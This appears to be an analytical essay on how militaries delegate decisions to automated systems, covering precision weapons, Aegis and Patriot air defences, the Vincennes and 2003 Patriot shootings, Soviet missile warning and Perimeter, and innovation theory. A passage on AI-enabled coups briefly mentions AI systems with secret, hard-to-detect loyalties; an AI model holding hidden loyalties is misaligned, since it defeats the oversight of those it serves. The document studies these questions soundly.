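Precision weapons are bombs, shells and missiles that correct their course on the way to a target. In the Yom Kippur War of 1973, guided missiles let poorly trained Egyptian soldiers destroy the tanks of the much better Israeli army from a distance. Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, notes that losses like those on both sides would soon have exhausted the NATO and Warsaw Pact armies in Europe, so both alliances paid close attention. Farley was reviewing *The Culture of Military Innovation* by the political scientist Dima Adamsky, who asks why the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded so differently.

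Soviet officers were the first to develop a theory of precision warfare, but they could not build most of the systems they described. From the mid-1970s they discussed whether precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerized command would together transform conventional war, as DefenceTalk's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* describes. They expected front lines to matter less because an army could cripple an enemy force still assembling far to the rear.

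The United States had precision weapons first, but for years its officers saw them mainly as a way to get more out of their existing forces. In 1992 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small group that studied long-term military competition, circulated a paper on whether the Soviet theorists had been right.

Israel used the new methods before it had a full theory of them. In June 1982, its air force used drones and decoys to make Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon switch on their radars, then destroyed most of the batteries. According to Farley's account of the book, the Israeli military did not properly combine doctrine and technology until the late 1990s, working closely with the Americans.

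Adamsky attributes these different sequences to ways of thinking. In his account, Soviet thinkers looked for the overall pattern before they had the details, and their training inclined them to see military history as a series of revolutions. Americans and Israelis preferred practical problems and worked out the larger idea later. Adamsky draws on cultural psychology, which contrasts "high-context" societies, where people leave much unsaid and think in wholes, with "low-context" ones, where people are more explicit and analytical.

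Adamsky's scheme groups Israel with Russia as a high-context society, but Israel's military behaved more like the practical Americans. If a country can resemble either side depending on which trait the analyst chooses, the theory can explain almost any result.

Industrial weakness explains part of the Soviet case. Farley points out that the United States was far ahead in the relevant technologies, and that by the time Soviet officers agreed on the new theory, their country could no longer afford to act on it. Soviet culture may have produced the theory, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union never fielded the weapons in quantity.

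Threat also explains part of the order. The Americans were developing these weapons to destroy Soviet reinforcements before they reached the front, so Soviet officers had an obvious reason to think hard about them. Sapolsky, in a review of *Contemporary Military Innovation*, writes that the Soviets feared a capability they could not match and assumed the Americans would soon achieve everything they imagined. The Americans had a promising weapon for a specific problem, so they had less reason to rethink war as a whole. In 1982, Israel faced hostile missile batteries in a neighboring country.

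Culture may help explain why Soviet officers decided that war itself was changing, since a frightened army could have just asked for better camouflage or more tanks. But a national way of thinking cannot explain why some Americans agreed with them. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Office of Net Assessment, brought the Soviet ideas into American debates, and his staff had grown up in the same culture as the American officers who had failed to see the change. The habits of particular offices and services probably explain more here than national psychology.

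Farley has two further objections, both serious for a forecaster. The three countries are not independent cases, because the Americans learned from the Soviets and the Israelis from the Americans. It is also unclear whether Adamsky's framework could have predicted any of this.

The comparison also measures when each military developed a theory, not how much it delegated, and theory turned out to be a poor guide to practice. Someone who read only Soviet journals in 1980 would have expected the Soviet army to fight in this new way before anyone else, and American doctrine did not reflect what American weapons could already do.

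### What the services did with the new weapons

Comparing the services of one country removes some of these problems, since they face similar enemies and draw on the same industry. Thomas Mahnken's *Technology and the American Way of War Since 1945* (2008) argues that the American services have shaped technology to suit their purposes more often than they have changed their purposes to suit it. In the early 1950s, for instance, bomber officers ran the Air Force, and it gave bombers much higher priority than ballistic missiles. Guided bombs were easier for the service to accept because they made crewed aircraft better at hitting chosen targets, which it already wanted to do.

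The history of the aircraft carrier shows a similar pattern. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, when it was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first expected carrier planes to spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield. Michael Horowitz, who tells this story in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), warns that the United States could end up in the Royal Navy's position with AI. A service's old preferences are therefore a useful clue to which AI applications it will try first, but less useful for predicting who will be in charge of them.

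With precision weapons, authority often moved upward. A laser-guided bomb makes the last corrections to its aim, but people still choose and mark the target. When a bomb can hit one particular building, a general or a president has more reason to choose the building. The air commander who directed individual aircraft over Bosnia in 1995 was an early example. During the Kosovo war in 1999, political leaders in Washington, London and Paris reviewed some targets themselves.

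These Western forces professed mission command, but accurate weapons and good communications still moved decisions up to senior leaders. The stakes probably mattered more, because one badly chosen target could have split the alliance in each of those wars. In a large war with thousands of targets a day, the same leaders might have had no time to interfere.

### What carries over to AI

Radar provided information for decisions and guided weapons carried them out, but people still chose which raids to intercept and which targets to attack. These cases can therefore help estimate whether a military will reorganize its command around a machine's output, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will let a machine choose. Air defenses that can fire automatically are a closer comparison for that.

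The closest parallel to AI in the British system is the trained RAF staff in the filter room, who did work that software can now do. They merged reports, discarded what they thought was surplus and labeled aircraft as hostile. Commanders lower down saw the result instead of the raw reports.

AI errors may be harder to catch than radar errors were. Dowding wrote that radar estimates of a formation's size were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 percent. Fighter Command knew this, and its pilots usually found out the true size when they met the enemy. But if software infers that a column of trucks is preparing an artillery position and the column is then destroyed, there may be nothing left to show whether the inference was right.

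AI also covers many devices and uses. Horowitz compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which made many other machines possible, and notes that most research on technology and international politics deals with specific, mature technologies. A navy will have no single date on which it adopts AI, as a warship had for its first radar. Forecasters should match each historical case to a particular use of AI, such as comparing the filter room with software that merges sensor reports, rather than draw one lesson from radar for all military AI.

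The practical lessons from radar seem to carry over. Most of these militaries had the equipment well before they had useful command arrangements, and they often lacked ordinary things such as telephone lines, liaison officers and space for a plotting table.

### Famous successes and the base rate

Britain's radar system is famous because it worked. *80 years on from the Battle of Britain* (2020), a blog post from the British military's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, presents the system's core principles as still relevant to defense. NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher, has also carried an article on the radar chain. Famous successes are reasonable for a military to study if it wants to improve, but they are a bad sample for estimating how often militaries reorganize command around a new device.

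Suppose 20 militaries acquire a device and five of them reorganize command around it within ten years, a true rate of 25 percent. Historians write about four of those five, because something interesting happened, but only two of the other 15. A forecaster who relies on these histories will find four reorganizations in six cases, or 67 percent, no matter how carefully he or she reads them.

The time limit a forecaster sets can affect the rate as much as the choice of cases. Four of the militaries in the radar comparison had usable sets. Only Britain had clearly moved authority to controllers at its first serious test in combat, but Germany and the US Navy had done so by 1945. The rate is therefore one in four at the first test and at least three in four by 1945. Four great powers in a world war are also not typical of militaries in general.

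The starting date is just as easy to get wrong. Britain needed about five years if the count begins with the radar demonstration of 1935, but it already had a plotting room and a network of observers in the First World War. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System*, nearly two decades passed before the RAF created a dedicated organization for air defense.

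More recent research has a different bias. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, writes that much of the best work depended on unusual openness from mostly Western militaries that wanted to learn from Iraq and Afghanistan. Militaries that invite academics to study their mistakes are probably also atypical in how they handle new technology. Lindsay's book on information technology, for example, uses one British case and three American ones. In *Roundtable XII-9* (Grauer, Biddle and colleagues, 2021), two reviewers of the book questioned how Lindsay had chosen the cases and whether they could do more than illustrate the theory. Lindsay had described the project as conjecture, which seems fair.

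Lindsay's theory also suggests why forecasters should not count a past success indefinitely. A fixed routine works well against a predictable enemy, which gives the enemy a reason to become less predictable. A forecaster using data on the German night defenses only through 1941 would count ground control as a success. But each zone could direct only one fighter at a time, so in 1942 the RAF began sending its bombers through a few zones in a dense stream, and the controllers could deal with only a handful of them.

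Some reorganizations do harm from the start. Kendrick Kuo's *Dangerous Changes* (2022) argues that the British army specialized too heavily in tanks between the world wars, neglected the older arms that tanks needed alongside them, and suffered for it in North Africa. Histories that equate innovation with success tend to leave out such cases.

A forecaster should list every military that had access to the device before finding out what each one did with it. The list should include those that bought it but left it in a warehouse, and those that saw a demonstration but didn't buy it, as the shipping companies did in 1904. The forecaster should also set the time limit in advance and give less weight to militaries that copied each other. The resulting set of cases is small and uneven, so for radar and precision weapons it supports only a wide range of starting probabilities.

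## What militaries delegated to automated air defence and missile warning

Unlike the radar systems of the Second World War, some later air defenses can select and fire at targets automatically. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, its Phalanx gun and the US Army's Patriot missile battery can all do this under conditions that people define in advance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out. These are the closest precedents for delegating attacks to AI, although they follow rules that engineers wrote, while most current AI learns from data. Missile-warning computers are also a close precedent, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

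### Aegis and Patriot

Aegis and Patriot do much the same job, one from ships and the other from land. Each tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors toward them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, matched the settings of the two systems:

| What the system does | What the crew does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Labels each one friend, unknown or hostile, and decides whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification |
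| Labels the tracks | Decides whether to fire | Three separate rules, for querying transponders, labeling tracks and removing clutter | Automatic identification |
| Picks out threats | Fires | "Auto SM" | Semiautomatic engagement |
| Picks out threats and fires | Can stop it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic engagement |

Only the last row puts the human on the loop instead of in it. Army guidance from 2002 made that setting Patriot's default because crews would have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Navy training and doctrine favored human decisions. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify each aircraft on an Aegis ship, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an automatic setting.

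Both services also work under rules of engagement that commanders write for each theater of war. Within those rules, an Aegis captain issues the ship's battle orders and certifies the officers who stand watch. A Patriot unit belongs to the Army but fights under Air Force control, so its crew has less say over when it may fire.

Navy and Army crews also trained differently. A 1991 Navy manual warned sailors that the equipment that told friend from foe might be faulty. Army instructors relied on rote drills and taught crews to trust Patriot. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing in which officials admitted that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

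Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army was biased toward the system and the Navy toward the human. Both services are American, so national culture cannot explain the difference. Service culture might, but so might the services' missions and the designs of their systems. The Navy's Aegis cruisers often operate among airliners, while the main task of the Army's Patriot by 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. Aegis crews could automate one task at a time, whereas Patriot's automatic mode was close to all or nothing.

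The evidence of the Navy's caution also has problems. The manual appeared three years after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, so it may reflect a lesson from that disaster more than an old habit. It also told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they received no correct reply, so distrust of the equipment did not make them less willing to fire. And the Navy trusts automation elsewhere. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) notes that F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft more safely.

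### How the Army came to trust Patriot

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Army initially told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984. Hawley had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defense against nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where the sky was crowded and mistakes were much more likely.

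From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which move too fast for a crew to handle each step. In the 1991 Gulf War crews switched it to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was very pleased with the results. Experts have disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped. A software timing error caused it to miss one Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The Army nevertheless cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper about the risks of automatic operation, but could not persuade the Army's system and training developers.

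The Army reversed its guidance within two decades. A new threat and an apparent success explain the reversal better than any lasting trait of Army culture. But culture may help explain why the Army ignored the warnings, including reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft.

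On March 23 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defense. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, as Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* (2024). The crew fired, killing both airmen.

Commanders now wanted a second check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, but they left the software in automatic mode. Two days after the first shooting, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

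About a week later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only meant them to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

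The first shooting is a fairly clear case of automation bias. In the second, an officer unknowingly gave the machine permission to fire. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. Patriot's effective mark would therefore be further right on the delegation grid than its formal one.

The crews had some reason to trust the software, since it rarely made this mistake, with two shootings in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even at that low rate, the two shootings made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, a share that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A crew that knew only how rarely the software misjudged an aircraft would have badly underestimated the chance that a particular target was friendly.

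Ding mostly blames how the Pentagon buys software. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in exercises, but the contractor postponed most testing with soldiers until it was too late to change the design. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, treats the shootings as "normal accidents", which complicated and tightly linked systems will eventually produce no matter who runs them. Both explanations help account for the machine's errors, but the Army's training and its confidence after 1991 probably better explain why the crews trusted its output.

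### The Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. During the airliner's seven minutes in the air, one of the cruiser's guns jammed and the ship turned so sharply that books fell off the consoles.

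Aegis recorded its own data, so investigators could compare them with the crew's reports. This timeline comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with distances in nautical miles:

| Minutes after takeoff | Aegis data | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | New track, 47 miles away | Labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
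| 3 | Climbing past 6,000 feet | Reported a transponder code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 4 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | Told the task force commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 5 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | Held fire and repeated radio warnings, which got no answer |
| 6 | Climbing from 11,000 to 12,000 feet | Began to report that it was descending |
| 7 | Nearly 13,000 feet, 10 miles away | Launched two missiles after the captain turned the firing key |

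The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

The F-14 report probably came from a mistake at one console. A sailor selected the airliner on his screen but for almost 90 seconds left a separate receiver pointed at the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. An officer called out that the track might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain. It came mainly from a petty officer, and the captain's air warfare adviser passed it on without checking the altitude on his own console. The adviser later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain, Will Rogers, was busy with the gunboats and made his final decision in less than a minute. Navy doctors suggested that the petty officer, already convinced he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that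 belief.

General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, noted that Rogers practiced the Navy's "command by negation" with his own crew, which made him rely even more on his adviser. The Navy's tradition of trusting subordinates thus helped a false report reach the captain unchecked. This is the best evidence from the incident that culture mattered, though it comes from a single case.

Two men on the frigate USS Sides, a ship in the same navy about 18 miles away, thought the aircraft was a regular passenger flight. Their captain judged that it was no threat, but he was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying toward his ship. Those circumstances probably explain more of the difference between the two crews' judgments than culture does.

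Patriot crews accepted a machine's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew acted on wrong human reports even though Aegis had the right altitude. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. This was not a pure case of algorithm aversion, because nobody is known to have read the correct altitude and decided that the computer was wrong.

The official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had never been able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis had recorded a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but military aircraft could send such codes too.

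The displays made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and smaller ones gave it only as a number. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show whether an aircraft was climbing. Ding thinks that even an experienced crew might have struggled. He also reports a theory that Aegis reassigned the airliner's first track number to an American plane, so sailors who asked about the old number got information about the wrong aircraft. The official investigators had rejected the idea of such a mix-up.

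Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigators recommended no discipline, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the adviser. After the Patriot shootings, by contrast, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Officers who followed these outcomes might have concluded that it was safer to trust a colleague than a machine, but two cases with such different victims are weak evidence for that.

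### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, Soviet forces were already on alert because they feared retaliation for shooting down a Korean airliner and killing 269 people three weeks earlier.

The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, then saw Oko report four more launches. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles, that he knew Oko was new and had faults, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

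Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He had no authority to launch missiles, although popular versions of the story give him that decision. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had told them the warning was real, and much of the detail comes from interviews he gave years later. But the Soviet Union clearly had a person check the computer's warning, and that person rejected it.

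Petrov doubted the machine even though he served under rigid command. He was an engineer who knew the system well, and his expertise may have mattered more than his military's culture. American warning computers also made mistakes. In 1979 someone loaded data from a training tape, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against an attack that was not happening.

### Perimeter

Perimeter is a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described it in *The New York Times* in 1993. The journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system.

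The best-documented part is a set of command rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to nuclear missiles. The Soviet military tested the system in 1984 and put it into service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that it was still in service.

The rest depends more on the testimony of Yarynich and a few others. In their account, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and tremors, and test whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would receive authority to launch the command rockets.

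According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but did not build it, contrary to the legend of a doomsday machine that is always armed and needs no people. Officers probably still make the final decision, but outsiders cannot verify the system's current settings.

Automating part of the launch decision extended central control in an already centralized Soviet state. With Perimeter, leaders could keep control while they were alive and choose the conditions under which it would pass to someone else. The alternative was to authorize generals in advance to launch, which a leader who feared disobedience might like even less. The command rockets could also send orders straight to the missiles without relying on the crews who normally launched them. This use of automation fits theories that link the design of launch authority to leaders' trust in their officers.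 Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real.

Fear of a sudden strike explains much of the Soviet backup launch system without reference to culture. From late 1983 the United States based missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. The Americans similarly feared that a strike could kill their own leaders. They also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, and they kept a general in the air around the clock to take command if headquarters was destroyed. But only the Soviet system is known to have used sensors to determine when authority would pass to junior officers. Culture might explain that difference, but so might geography and technology.

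### Time pressure and culture

Missile defense leaves people less time than almost any other military task. Iraq's Al Samoud missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, and its longer-range Al Hussein six to seven, according to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Suppose an officer has two minutes to launch interceptors in time and needs 30 seconds to check each incoming missile, which is enough time to check four. If 20 arrive together, the other 16 will get through unless the system fires by itself or the officer approves firing at them without checking. Even Hawley, who thinks people are very poor at supervising such systems, accepts that a defense against a mass attack has to be nearly autonomous.

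The same pressure led to different levels of delegation for different weapons on a single ship. The Vincennes had one working Phalanx gun, a last defense against missiles seconds from impact. The crew kept the gun in automatic mode but set to hold fire, while the captain had to turn a key to launch the longer-range missiles.

But even when time is short, a military can evidently take back authority within days if a machine kills friendly forces and the enemy threat seems small. After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that threatened the defended areas, so the order did no harm. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

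Almost any capable military, whatever its culture, will therefore probably allow automatic fire in an emergency to defend against missile salvos. Culture could have more influence on how soon crews switch to automatic mode, how well they train to question it, and whether they leave it on among friendly aircraft.

According to the Defense Science Board, four other coalition countries fielded 22 Patriot units in the 2003 war, alongside as many as 40 American ones. All of them had versions of the same system and faced the same enemy, so differences in how their crews trained and which modes they used would be better evidence about culture than the comparison between Aegis and Patriot.

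## Which organizational features predict delegation

A forecaster comparing how several armies' Patriot crews behave needs to know which of their habits should matter. Political scientists have long studied the related questions of why militaries change the way they fight and when leaders give officers the ability to launch nuclear weapons. Most of this work concerns delegation to people, so applying it to machines takes some extrapolation.

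### Who can make a military change

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen used two theories to study France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. In organization theory, militaries keep to their routines because these reduce uncertainty. In balance-of-power theory, a threatened state overrides those routines. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* summarizes Posen as finding that change came from the top down, driven largely by civilian leaders. Applied to AI, these ideas imply that officers will delegate little beyond routine work when threats are low, and that delegation will speed up when an enemy looks dangerous and civilian leaders intervene.

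Rosen, in *Winning the Next War*, found that civilian leaders had little influence on major innovations. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), change came from inside the services and required senior officers to offer a new idea of how their service would fight and to create paths to promotion for young officers who fitted it. On this view, promotion lists could help forecast delegation. An army that has drone units but never promotes their officers to general will probably keep AI in a supporting role. A lieutenant who specializes in AI today may need more than 20 years to become a general, which helps explain why Rosen expected major changes to take so long.

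Kier's French case fits neither theory well. Civilians caused the change of doctrine, but they were worried about their own army, not Germany, and they did not choose the new doctrine.

According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, a military will adopt an innovation sooner if it costs little and disrupts the organization little. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz gives two signs of disruption: the innovation changes what the military regards as its critical task, or it lowers the status of the people who run the organization. Project Maven, the American program for analyzing drone footage, did neither, so it was fairly easy to introduce. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, could have disrupted naval aviation, and the US military did not fund its production.

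Horowitz expects young militaries that spend heavily on research and define their task broadly to adopt AI most readily. He acknowledges that such cultural arguments risk being circular. His theory covers only adoption, which predicts delegation poorly.

### Which decisions suit a machine

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2020) distinguish prediction from judgment. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a warm shape is a truck. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. They expect automation to work best where data is plentiful and people can define the goal in advance, as in supply and administration. They expect people to keep the advantage where data is sparse and the goal is hard to define, as in strategy. Intelligence work often has plenty of data but goals that are hard to define, so it suits people and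 machines working together.

A clear goal combined with poor data is dangerous because the task looks easy to automate. In 2003, for example, Patriot crews had a clear rule for firing at an anti-radiation missile, but the system had wrong information about what it was tracking.

On this theory, delegation should vary more between tasks than between countries. Where countries do differ, those with stable institutions and good records should automate more successfully, since software learns from those records. This prediction is more about how well countries will automate than whether they will try.

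The boundary between the two kinds of task has moved since 2020, as newer models also draft plans and compare options. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) still argued that AI makes people more important in war. This is probably right about one part of command, because somebody has to decide how many casualties to accept in taking a bridge, even if software then plans the attack. An enemy can also change its behavior so that earlier data no longer applies.

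### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

Leaders want nuclear weapons to work whenever they order a launch and never otherwise. Measures that help with one goal tend to harm the other. If a president lets generals launch on their own authority, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a general could start a nuclear war without permission. Scholars call this extreme delegative control and the opposite extreme assertive control.

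The political scientist Peter Feaver set out a theory of how governments choose whether to delegate control of nuclear weapons in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*. He reasoned from general principles because reliable data on new nuclear states was scarce. He predicted that governments would delegate more if they had stable relations with their armed forces and would keep control if they feared their officers.

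Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, has three objections to this line of work. It draws almost entirely on American experience, although newer nuclear states face different pressures. Every nuclear state must also hand weapons to military operators at some point if it wants to use them, so the useful question is when. Finally, earlier theories give no answer when a government fears both its generals and a stronger neighbor. Arceneaux proposes these answers:

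| | No serious domestic threat to the government | Serious domestic threat |
|---|---|---|
| **A nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces** | Officers can launch even in peacetime | Leaders keep control in peacetime and hand it over early in a crisis |
| **No such enemy** | Officers can launch if the military is already independent, and cannot if civilians closely manage it | Leaders keep control until late in a crisis |

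Arceneaux examined India, Pakistan and apartheid South Africa, partly through interviews with officials. The theory includes timing, so it is also useful for forecasting delegation to AI. A military might run its targeting software in an advisory mode for years and switch it to automatic in the first hour of a war. An observer who filled in the delegation grid only in peacetime would miss the switch, so a forecast should specify the conditions it covers.

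### Leaders who distrust their officers

Feaver and Arceneaux explain when leaders withhold authority from officers, but not whether those leaders will give it to machines instead. According to the substitution thesis, leaders who distrust their officers will use AI to replace those officers' judgment. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can keep control, and that this could especially appeal to a regime that fears a coup. They treat this as one motive among several, and expect risky automation mainly from states that fear losing their ability to retaliate.

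Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even dictators now depend on soldiers, who can refuse an order. Fully autonomous weapons could remove that dependence by obeying a single person.

The opposing view is that leaders who distrust people will also distrust machines. Breaking Defense treats the Chinese military's low confidence in its junior officers as a sign that its leaders will be reluctant to delegate to AI. Such leaders may also worry about who wrote the software, and Forethought itself warns that an AI system could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Machines also still need people to arm and repair them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but leaves them relying on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey.

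Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear who controls the software. If headquarters writes the rules and every battery follows them, a leader who distrusts captains gains control by automating. Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly argue that when people can specify in advance what to do in each case, one decision at the top can govern many situations, which encourages leaders to centralize. But if the software runs on a captain's own drones and helps the captain find and strike targets without asking permission, the same leader has good reason to forbid it. The substitution thesis is therefore more plausible for AI that centralizes control, and the opposing view is more plausible for AI that disperses it. One military could easily automate its headquarters while keeping AI away from its captains.

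The best historical support for the substitution thesis is Perimeter, the Soviet backup launch system, which let leaders avoid giving generals launch authority in advance. But it is only one case, and fear of an American first strike also explains much of why the Soviets built it.

A leader who centralizes control might not foresee that when one set of rules directs every battery, a mistake in the rules can reach every battery. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), which examines AI's role in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Complex systems need people on the spot who can deal with surprises, but tightly coupled systems, in which one failure quickly causes another, need central control. A network of automated weapons is likely to be both complex and tightly coupled.

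### A rule with numbers

A simple rule shows how much the cultural part of this choice can matter. A commander should delegate a decision to a machine if

*machine's expected error cost + loss of control < human's expected error cost + loss of control + delay*

Expected harm from error is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. Loss of control is how much the commander minds letting someone or something else decide. Loss of control is the cultural term, because two commanders with the same software and lieutenants could weigh it differently.

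Suppose a brigade must choose whether software, a lieutenant at the front, or its own headquarters decides which suspected vehicles its guns will fire at. A wrong decision loses 100 points. The software is wrong 8 percent of the time, the lieutenant 5 percent, and headquarters, which sees less of the ground, 6 percent. Some targets escape while a person decides, which loses 4 points if the lieutenant decides and 9 if headquarters does. In an army that trusts its lieutenants, the commander counts giving up control as a loss of 2 points if the lieutenant decides and 6 if the software does. Keeping the decision at headquarters gives up no control.

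Only the loss of control changes in the table below. Each sum gives error, then loss of control, then delay:

| Army | Software | Lieutenant | Headquarters | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its lieutenants | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 | 6 + 0 + 9 = 15 | Lieutenant |
| Distrusts its lieutenants | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 | 5 + 7 + 4 = 16 | 6 + 0 + 9 = 15 | Software |
| Distrusts its lieutenants and the software | 8 + 11 + 0 = 19 | 5 + 7 + 4 = 16 | 6 + 0 + 9 = 15 | Headquarters |

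The army that distrusts only its lieutenants behaves as the substitution thesis predicts. If an army distrusts software equally, 5 points count against both the lieutenant and the software. The lieutenant keeps the same 3-point advantage over the software as in the trusting army, but headquarters is now preferable to both. To predict delegation, forecasters therefore need to know how much officers trust the software as well as their subordinates. Trust in the software will depend partly on who writes its rules.

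These numbers are invented and were chosen to make the options close. If the software were wrong 20 percent of the time, none of these three armies would choose it. Culture matters most when neither option has a strong practical advantage.

### Error, blame, status and skill

Tolerance of error should lead a military to delegate more to AI, though there is little direct evidence. In a force that accepts honest mistakes, an officer who allows one faces milder consequences. Such a force can try software on minor decisions, learn where it fails, and extend its authority gradually. It may also have practice in setting limits on risk. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) explains that under mission command, leaders set a risk threshold for their subordinates. They could set one for software in a similar way. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriot in 2003 suggest that tolerance can disappear within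 days if the machine kills friendly forces.

Personal accountability could reduce delegation in the rules but increase it in practice. If one named officer answers for everything the software does, that officer has reason to insist on approving each action, which lowers formal delegation. But the officer may also find it easier to defend following the software's recommendation than overruling it, and would then approve nearly everything, which raises effective delegation. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether inquiries ever excuse an officer who overruled the software and turned out to be wrong.

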